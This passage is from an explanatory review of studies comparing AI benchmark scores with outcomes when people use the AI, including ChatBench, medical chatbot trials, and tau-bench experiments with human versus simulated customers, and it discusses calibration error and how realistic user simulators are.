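The second large study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard benchmark. Participants answered some questions alone and others with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. The main study had 650 paid participants in the United States, who received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The published dataset, which also includes two pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

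Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, but could otherwise use it however they liked. Some answered each question by themselves first, while others went straight to the AI. The table below shows results for the second group.

| Subject | People alone / GPT-4o alone / together | People alone / Llama alone / together |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% / 99% / 92% | 81% / 88% / 86% |
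| High school mathematics | 41% / 85% / 70% | 45% / 64% / 62% |
| College mathematics | 28% / 73% / 52% | 40% / 41% / 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% / 97% / 84% | 46% / 62% / 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% / 72% / 79% | 79% / 49% / 72% |

People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone or better, partly because they sometimes noticed its mistakes. An AI's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people do with its help, depending on how good the AI and its users are at the task.

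The AI-alone scores in the table come from free-text answers, where the model received the question and could reply at any length. Many benchmarks instead require a single letter as the answer, and Llama scored only 43% in elementary mathematics under that requirement. Scores from this format, with a few worked examples in the prompt, differed from the joint outcome by 21 points on average, compared with 10 for the free-text scores. An evaluator who can't run a study with people can thus improve the estimate considerably by letting the model answer as it would in a chat.

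Even the free-text scores only weakly predicted the joint results on individual questions. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas two sets of results from the same source would have correlated at about 0.9.

Most of the difference seems to come from how people phrase their questions. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message did not closely restate the original question. Users often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as one of the numbers in a maths problem.

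In the Oxford study, by contrast, much of the loss came after the AI had made a correct suggestion. This may be because ChatBench users who received a clear answer only had to match it to one of four options, while the Oxford participants had to choose among several possible illnesses.

ChatBench probably made the effect of phrasing larger by disabling copy and paste. The researchers reasoned that people with a question of their own usually have it in their heads, not on the screen. This is reasonable for someone asking about a stomach ache, but less so for a student with a worksheet, who can photograph it or paste it in.

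ChatBench also suggests that the AI helped, which the Oxford study didn't find. Participants who first answered by themselves corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the AI, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But these participants had no other help, while the Oxford control group could search the web. ChatBench therefore suggests that the AI was better than no help, but doesn't show whether it was better than a web search.

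For a developer choosing between models, how much the gap between them changes when people use them may matter most. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people with GPT-4o led people with Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. With a gap that small, a company might prefer the smaller model because it is cheaper or runs on a phone. In the Oxford study, the models' order also changed. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions alone, but a relevant condition came up most often in conversations with Command R+. However, the differences between models in conversation were mostly within the margin of error.

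Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o as a simulated user, training it further on their real conversations about 237 of the questions and testing it on the other 159. Before this training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated the joint outcome. The training raised the correlation between its results and people's from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for conversations with Llama.

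For Llama, however, the model's free-text score alone had a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little. The test used new questions but the same two models and the same kind of participants, so it doesn't show that the simulator could predict how people would do with a future model, which is what a developer would most like to know.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

All these models are now old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had retired the model used in the Oxford study and that its current models answer health questions much better. One of the study's authors replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that research on newer versions points to the same problems in deciding how urgently patients need care, but didn't name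 any studies.

Higher scores for the AI alone can't show that newer models help people more. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge could add at most about five percentage points. The remaining room for improvement is in getting information from users and helping them recognise the right answer. Newer models may well be better at both, but showing this requires a test with users.

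In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four scripted patients whose first messages were vague. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning. They later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can be life-threatening, but none of the models had asked about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply.

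A short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first reduced the 9 cases to none, so this behaviour is easy to change, at least with scripted patients. The doctors chose the four test cases to expose the problem, and each ran only once per model, so the numbers don't show how common it is. Many of the replies also included good questions after the advice, but a test with a scripted patient can't show whether a sick person would read that far, which would affect the joint outcome.

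AI tested alone can also give inconsistent answers. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 received the same cases several times. For 42% of the cases, its recommendation was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The closest evidence on newer models with non-expert users comes from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models of 2025 and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Their odds of a correct answer were about four times those of novices with only the internet. Unlike in the Oxford study, the AI clearly improved on web search. But on most of the tests, novices with AI still scored below the best model working alone. The study had only 57 participants.

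The gap between an AI's test scores and what people achieve with its help may be larger for practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI access did not significantly affect whether 153 novices completed a set of laboratory tasks, even though models of that generation did very well on written biology tests. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

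These results show that the gap between how AI scores alone and what people achieve with its help persisted with 2025 models. They don't show whether the gap has shrunk, because the tasks and participants differ too much from those in the Oxford study. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a more direct comparison. Laypeople diagnose common illnesses with either DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers compare their results with those of the model alone and of doctors.

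The user's own knowledge also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details to report and can judge a list of suggestions better than laypeople can, so they are less likely to leave out information the model needs or overlook a correct diagnosis it suggests.

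AI may help clinicians without improving their patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which some clinicians had AI help and others didn't. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, with no significant difference after statistical adjustment. Failures were rare even without AI, which left little room for it to reduce them.

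### From patient actors to real patients

AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses, is the best-known medical AI to have been tested first with trained actors and then with real patients. Google modelled the simulated consultations on the practical exams that medical students take. In those studies, AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was as good as that of primary care doctors, and in some respects better.

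In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried an adapted version with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in to clarify or correct something in three cases.

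The analysis covered the 98 patients who also kept their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was among AMIE's suggestions in 90% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in first place in 56%. Reviewers rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, without knowing which were which. They also found no significant difference in how safe and appropriate the treatment plans were, but judged the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective.

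AMIE's good behaviour with actors broadly carried over to real patients, but the study had no control group and didn't measure whether patients made better decisions after talking to AMIE. Each patient also had a debriefing with the supervising doctor straight after the chat and saw a clinician a few days later. In the Oxford study, by contrast, participants had to act on the AI's advice alone, and many of the right answers didn't make it into their decisions.

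AMIE also does more than an ordinary chatbot to prevent the earlier losses. It leads the conversation, asks for missing information and, before suggesting any diagnosis, summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. The Oxford participants mostly had to decide what to mention. Results from actors may carry over to real patients more easily when the AI leads the interview, because less depends on what the patient thinks to say.

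The 90% figure also needs some caution. The clinic's staff received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, and for 52 of the 98 patients the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, the figure would overstate AMIE's accuracy. Accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients, though it was also high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

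The patients were also an easier group than the general public. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

Even so, real patients did things that actors with an assigned case don't do. Two patients wanted to talk about something other than the reason they had given for booking the appointment. The researchers had to exclude both partway through their chats, one because of a pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem.

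## Do simulated users give AI agents the same scores as people do?

The Oxford study compared people with only one simulator. In customer service, dozens of simulators and hundreds of people have worked through the same tasks with the same AI agent, a language model that can look things up and take actions such as issuing a refund.

Much of this work uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It has 115 tasks for a fictional online shop and 50 for a fictional airline, with databases of customers, orders and flights.

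### How tau-bench works

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two requests, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

1. A language model receives these instructions and plays Mei. In the original version this was GPT-4. The agent can't see the instructions.
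2. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools for looking up orders and products, cancelling or changing orders, and arranging returns and exchanges. It can read and change the database only through these tools, and the simulated customer sees only the agent's messages.
3. The two write to each other until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any information that the customer needed.

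For Mei, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card, and the agent must have mentioned the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee good service, since the agent might have returned the bottle without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires.

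This check works only if each task has exactly one correct result. Yao and colleagues therefore had an agent attempt each task and kept rewriting the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity, for example about which card should receive a refund. The scoring is fast and objective as a result, but the simulated customers in tau-bench have much more precise goals than many real customers.

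An evaluator can replace the simulated Mei with a person and leave the agent, tools, policy, task and scoring unchanged. Any difference in the success rate must then come from the customer or from chance.

### What happened when people played the customer

Zhou and colleagues paid 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three separate groups each covering the full set. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate, up to 77.8%.

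The 14-point gap is the largest overestimate among many simulators, so it isn't typical. But *CUEing User Simulators*, which reused most of these human conversations, found larger errors with some other simulators. When the simulator had no added personality, the success rate was off by 9 points with GPT 5.4 Mini playing the customer and by 21 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite or Llama 3.1 8B.

The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. GPT-4o is one example:

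| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

One participant answered the agent's request for a name and postcode with only "Daiki Johnson 80273". This participant needed eight messages to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, wrote in full sentences and needed three. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just identified as a different trip.

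Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" because they supply information early and stay cooperative when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but their study doesn't isolate the cause, since the simulators differ from people in many ways at once. GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human of the simulators, yet agents' success rates with it were among the closest to those with people.

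Participants also filled in a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did, by an average of 1.11 points on a three-point scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but its ratings for task completion were slightly lower. A developer who relied on simulated ratings would therefore overestimate how positively customers feel about the agent.

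The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each human participant had followed the role and answered the survey responsibly, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good enough. Some of the messier human behaviour may therefore be missing from the comparison.

### How calibration error measures the gap

Two success rates can have similar averages even if a simulator is badly wrong about particular kinds of task. Calibration error detects this by comparing the rates within groups of tasks, usually sorted by difficulty:

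E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the group's share of all the conversations or tasks.

Suppose that the kettle shop sorts its test cases into three groups:

| Group | Share of cases | With simulated users | With people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 50% | 10 |
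| Hard | 20% | 20% | 45% | 25 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 points. The overall success rates, 67% with simulated users and 64% with people, differ by only 3 points because the simulated rate is too low on hard cases and too high on the others, and these errors partly cancel out.

Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in this formula, so chance alone produces a calibration error above zero. A fair baseline is therefore the error between two groups of people, which Zhou and colleagues measured at 8.1 points. Of their 31 simulators, 20 had errors between 8 and 13 points, so most were not much further from people than the two groups of people were from each other. The worst, GPT-3.5-turbo, had an error of 33.9 points.

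### What the User-Sim Index can hide

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four behaviour scores cover how customers write, release information, handle uncertainty and questions, and react to errors. The other two cover the survey ratings and the success rates, and the success-rate score is 100 minus the calibration error in points.

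For each feature of behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29) = 6.7 for short messages and 47.6 for politeness. Groups of people score 92.7 on the whole index when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

A simulator can have a good index and still be a poor choice for measuring success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but an index of only 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo had a higher index, 62.1, despite having by far the largest calibration error. Success rates make up only a sixth of the index, so the difference of almost 26 points in calibration error changes the index by 4.3 points. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should look at the calibration error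 directly, and Zhou and colleagues report all six parts of the index separately.

They also tried to fix a simulator with a better prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to release information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, although people were at 6%, and emotional messages became rarer. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so it doesn't rule out that others would work. (Simulators trained on human conversations are the subject of the next section.)

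### Do simulators represent some people better than others?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant played the customer in 4 of 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent.

Before involving people, the researchers changed only the model that played the customer, on all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could report an improvement of almost nine points by switching the simulated customer, without changing the agent.

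With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Among these participants, the results differed a lot between white people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| US participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE |
|---|---|---|
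| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among the oldest participants, but only 22 of them were AAVE speakers, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the speakers of the other dialect were white, so something other than dialect could explain the difference. Both groups wrote about 12 to 13 words per message and were polite about equally often, so message length and politeness probably don't explain it. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with the other group.

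The calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Much of this difference comes from the agent's success rates, which were 39.4% with AAVE speakers and 50.6% with Standard American English speakers. The researchers chose the 18 tasks so that the success rate with simulated users would average 50%. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the simulated and real averages, so it had to be at least 10.6 points for AAVE speakers but only 0.6 for Standard American English speakers. A single simulated score can't show that the agent serves some customers much worse than others, however lifelike the simulator is.

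Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the researchers found no significant differences between countries. The calibration errors for these groups, between 15.6 and 18.9 points, should be treated with some caution because each group supplied only about 160 conversations, or 27 per level of difficulty. With samples that small, chance alone would produce an error of 7 or 8 points even if the simulated rates were exactly right.

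### Hard tasks may look too hard by chance

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants.

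Part of this pattern could come from how the researchers sorted the tasks, though this argument and its calculations are not from their paper. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and grouped the tasks by the number of successes. Some of the tasks with no successes may have been nearly impossible, but on others the agent was probably unlucky. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. In new conversations, the agent would on average do better on the tasks with no successes, even with the same simulator. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones.

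To get a sense of the size of this effect, suppose that the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of

(k + 1) / (5 + 2).

This gives a success rate of 14% for tasks with no successes and 57% for tasks with three. Luck in the five runs could therefore explain 14 of the 31 points by which simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points by which it overestimated success on the moderate ones.

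The overestimate could partly have another statistical cause. The tasks that are hard with simulated users may not be the ones that are hard with people. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, US participants would have a success rate of about 45% at every simulated success rate. Simulation would then seem to underestimate the agent on tasks with simulated rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, and overestimate it on the rest. The calibration error would be about 30 points, twice what Seshadri and colleagues found, so simulated difficulty does seem to partly predict difficulty with people. But a weak relationship is enough to produce some of the pattern, even if simulators have no special tendency to make hard tasks harder.

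The researchers also repeated the simulations after telling the simulated user to be polite only sparingly, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. However, under the same assumption of evenly spread success rates, rerunning the original simulator would also be expected to move about 11 tasks. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7% (from 45 to 42 of 90 conversations), so this test gives little support to the idea that politeness makes the agent's job easier.

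One solution is to sort the tasks using one set of simulated conversations and measure the success rate in a second set. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, which reduced the problem by making luck in a few conversations matter less.

### When the customer and the database disagree

All these success rates depend on an automatic check at the end of each conversation. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often disagreed with that check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They were thus about as likely to report success after a fail as after a pass.

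Some of these disagreements don't mean the check was wrong. If the policy forbids a refund, the agent should refuse, and the customer may fairly say the task wasn't completed. The survey had a separate answer for refusals that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations given that answer had officially passed. Participants also couldn't inspect the database, so they might leave satisfied after a refund had gone to the wrong card.

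But the check can also fail an agent whose solution satisfied the customer. If a person playing Mei Davis decides to exchange the chair after all, the agent may serve her well and still get a score of 0. A simulated user that keeps to its instructions doesn't cause this problem. So some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may come from people departing from the script, rather than from the agent serving them worse.

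Seshadri and colleagues examined the causes of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. They attributed 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively, to the agent alone. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see too many errors by the agent and too few misunderstandings.

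It's unclear how many of the human errors would occur outside a study. One participant's card described a shopper with $1,131 of credit left and an order of more than $1,160. The participant had to ask, in order, about splitting the payment, cancelling the most expensive item, switching to cheaper versions, and cancelling the order. A role-player can easily forget one of these steps, while someone with a real bill would be more likely to remember what they could afford. But real customers also change their minds and may not have their details at hand, so the success rate with them could be higher or lower than with role-players.

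### Do simulated users put agents in the right order?

Simulated users who volunteer everything could cause agents to be ranked in the wrong order, as with assistants A and B in the kettle example. Neither study can show how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent, but only with simulated customers. *CUEing User Simulators* lists comparing several agents with people as future work.

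Other studies have compared rankings, though on different tasks. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid crowdworkers used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing. They chose their own maths problem or writing topic, so they had a little more personal stake in the task than someone given a tau-bench card. With a basic simulator, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Giving the simulator a profile of each person's habits and preferences raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

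These figures don't directly show how well the simulator ranks assistants, because Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 combinations, each pairing an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation rises even if the simulator ranks the assistants in the wrong order. In the writing task, people also gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from the simulator giving those two low ratings as well.

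*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle people's emotions, compared model rankings from human annotators and simulated users. The annotators played an assigned person, talked to two unnamed models and chose the better one. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with another's, while the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. When a second simulator produces the same ranking as the first, the match may therefore reflect something the simulators share rather than how people would rank the models.

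The best evidence from real users comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The study ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps, games and designs, using about 1,000 sessions per agent with people who wanted the work done. Six simulators then replayed 351 other real sessions, responding to what the new agent did. The simulator that ranked agents best used the method from *SimulatorArena*. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.67 with the real one, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the best overall score in the study reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the right order. On a measure that combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them, a simulator based on the method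 of tau-bench's successor scored 33 out of 100, compared with 57 for the best.

An AI judge estimated satisfaction in both the real and the simulated sessions by classifying the user's reactions, such as accepting or rejecting the work. The study therefore compares apparent satisfaction, and the results could differ for task success. Even so, simulated users seem able to tell good agents from bad ones much of the time, but are not reliable enough to rank agents of similar quality.

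One pair of conversations shows how a simulated user can fail to tell two agents apart. The simulated user asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. It called both agents' packages "perfect", although one agent delivered the logo and banner as image files and the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator.

Measures of how lifelike a simulated user's behaviour is may not reveal that it favours one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to favour one agent, then checked whether various measures scored the biased conversations lower than unbiased ones. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did so in only 58% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Comparing the resulting agent ranking with the real one did so in 99%.

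## Can better simulated users close the gap?

A simulated customer can write like a real one and still make different decisions. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, uses "communicative fidelity" for how closely the writing matches and "decision fidelity" for how closely the decisions match. The tau-bench studies provide little evidence about decision fidelity, because a participant whose card says "return the water bottle" doesn't have to decide whether to return it.

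Chen's data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents seeking a match for an adult child through a Chinese matchmaking service. The parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, and in 793 of the conversations they paid.

### What customers do when they don't want to buy

Chen stopped conversations with parents about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, a language model received the parent's customer profile and the conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model with a separate prompt then rated both the real and the simulated message on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding to buy (4). The error is the simulated rating minus the real one, so a positive error means the simulated parent was rated closer to buying than the real parent.

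The main test used 374 conversations, with Claude as the simulator.

| Share of messages | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator's average error was 0.40 steps for people who never bought and 0.09 for people who did. One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked "How much?" A simulator built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave almost the same result. The difference between real and simulated customers was especially large after a sales pitch, when the customer seemed to be considering a purchase in 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones. A company that tested sales tactics on these simulated customers would greatly overestimate how much interest a pitch creates.

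Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but the average error is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Simulated buyers were 0.20 and 0.28 steps too keen at the first two points and 0.20 steps too reluctant at the last.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This reduced the error for non-buyers from 0.40 to 0.10, but the error for buyers moved to −0.19. The difference between the two groups barely changed. In Chen's view, the instruction made the simulator act uninterested but did not help it match that behaviour to the right customers.

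Even a perfect simulator would show part of this pattern, however, because nobody can tell from the conversation alone who will buy. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers write "busy" and leave, while the other half ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator would write each message half the time, so it would look too keen compared with the customers who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought. The errors of 0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers have the same form. Weighted by each group's share of customers (72% and 28%), they average about 0.02 steps, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen's comparison suggests.

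Even given this argument, the original simulator resisted too rarely in both groups. With the same weights, real customers resisted in about 22.5% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. The simulator also resisted equally often with future buyers and non-buyers, so it probably missed warning signs in the conversations.

The test also couldn't measure when a customer leaves, because Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written one. Software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes in Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* that companies check simulators against records that include unanswered messages and chats abandoned after one turn.

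### Why good assistants make poor users

Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Most simulated users are post-trained models instructed to act like customers. They have therefore learned to cooperate and give good answers, while real customers often do neither.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants judged whether a string of letters was an English word, and one of them rejected "seaplane".

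The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a person's response and recorded the probability p that the model assigned to that response. The score is −log p, so lower is better. A model that gave the "seaplane" mistake a probability of 40% would score 0.9, while one that gave it 1% would score 4.6. A model that always predicts correct responses therefore scores badly when people make mistakes.

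Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three model families. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, as base models got better at predicting people and post-training removed more of that ability. The post-trained models' greater confidence in the most likely answer can't fully explain the effect, because they were also less accurate.

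These were responses in experiments, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would play a customer with a kettle. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) observed a more direct failure in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They had a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, then had the assistant reply that it wasn't sure and needed help. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases.

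A longer description of the person may not help. Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the transcripts, but this barely changed how well models predicted individuals. Training on human behaviour helped much more. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier set of experiments, improved on its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations in tasks it hadn't seen. So post-training can make a model more like people if that is its purpose.

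### Training a model to write the user's messages

Naous and colleagues applied this idea to conversations. They trained a base model on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to produce UserLM. The model receives the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wants, then writes the user's next message or ends the conversation.

The researchers tested UserLM on conversations from people who weren't in the training data, and on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. On PRISM, its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an ordinary assistant of the same size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and 7.4 is roughly equivalent to having seven equally likely options. UserLM was also far better than GPT-4o at recognising when a user would stop, scoring 64 against 1 on a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missed endings and false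 alarms.

So UserLM resembles users better, including new ones, but the evidence that it predicts their results is weaker. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own. If real users leave out less or add fewer demands, UserLM makes the assistant look worse than it is.

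Chang and colleagues did compare their ChatBench simulator with people, and training improved its predictions, though they didn't test it with new AI models.

Some newer simulators are hard to tell from people. For *TRACER* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user who had the same profile, and tried to pick out the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, 61.8% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, and 49.5% of the time with the full TRACER method, which is no better than guessing. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator by rewarding replies that a judge mistakes for the real user's. These replies seemed more human than those of a simulator rewarded for similarity to the user's actual reply.

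How realistic a simulator seems also depends on the measure. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 came closest to real users' writing style, but a smaller, specially trained simulator was harder for an AI judge to distinguish from people. Even with that simulator, the judge was 38.7 percentage points from chance, where 50 would mean the judge could always tell the two apart.

### Copying one person's habits

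A cheaper approach is to give an ordinary model a description of how a particular person behaves. Dou and colleagues did this in SimulatorArena, using the profiles that brought simulated ratings closer to human ones. The profiles covered more than 25 traits, including grammar, message length and how the person gives feedback. In tutoring, they also cut the average simulated message from 90 words to 24, closer to the 16 that people wrote.

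Giving simulated users a profile is one of the few remedies that improved both their resemblance to real users and the prediction of human ratings. For tutoring, the best profile contained only habits of interaction, such as how often the student asks for clarification. Writing style alone had little effect, so imitating students' spelling mistakes may be less useful than imitating when they ask for help.

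But GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator then had to imitate. If a bad tutor made a student give short, impatient answers, the profile would describe an impatient student, and the simulator could reproduce the low rating partly for that reason. The test doesn't show how well profiles work for a new conversation with a new tutor. Dou and colleagues later used the simulators to rank 18 assistants, including several their human participants had never used.

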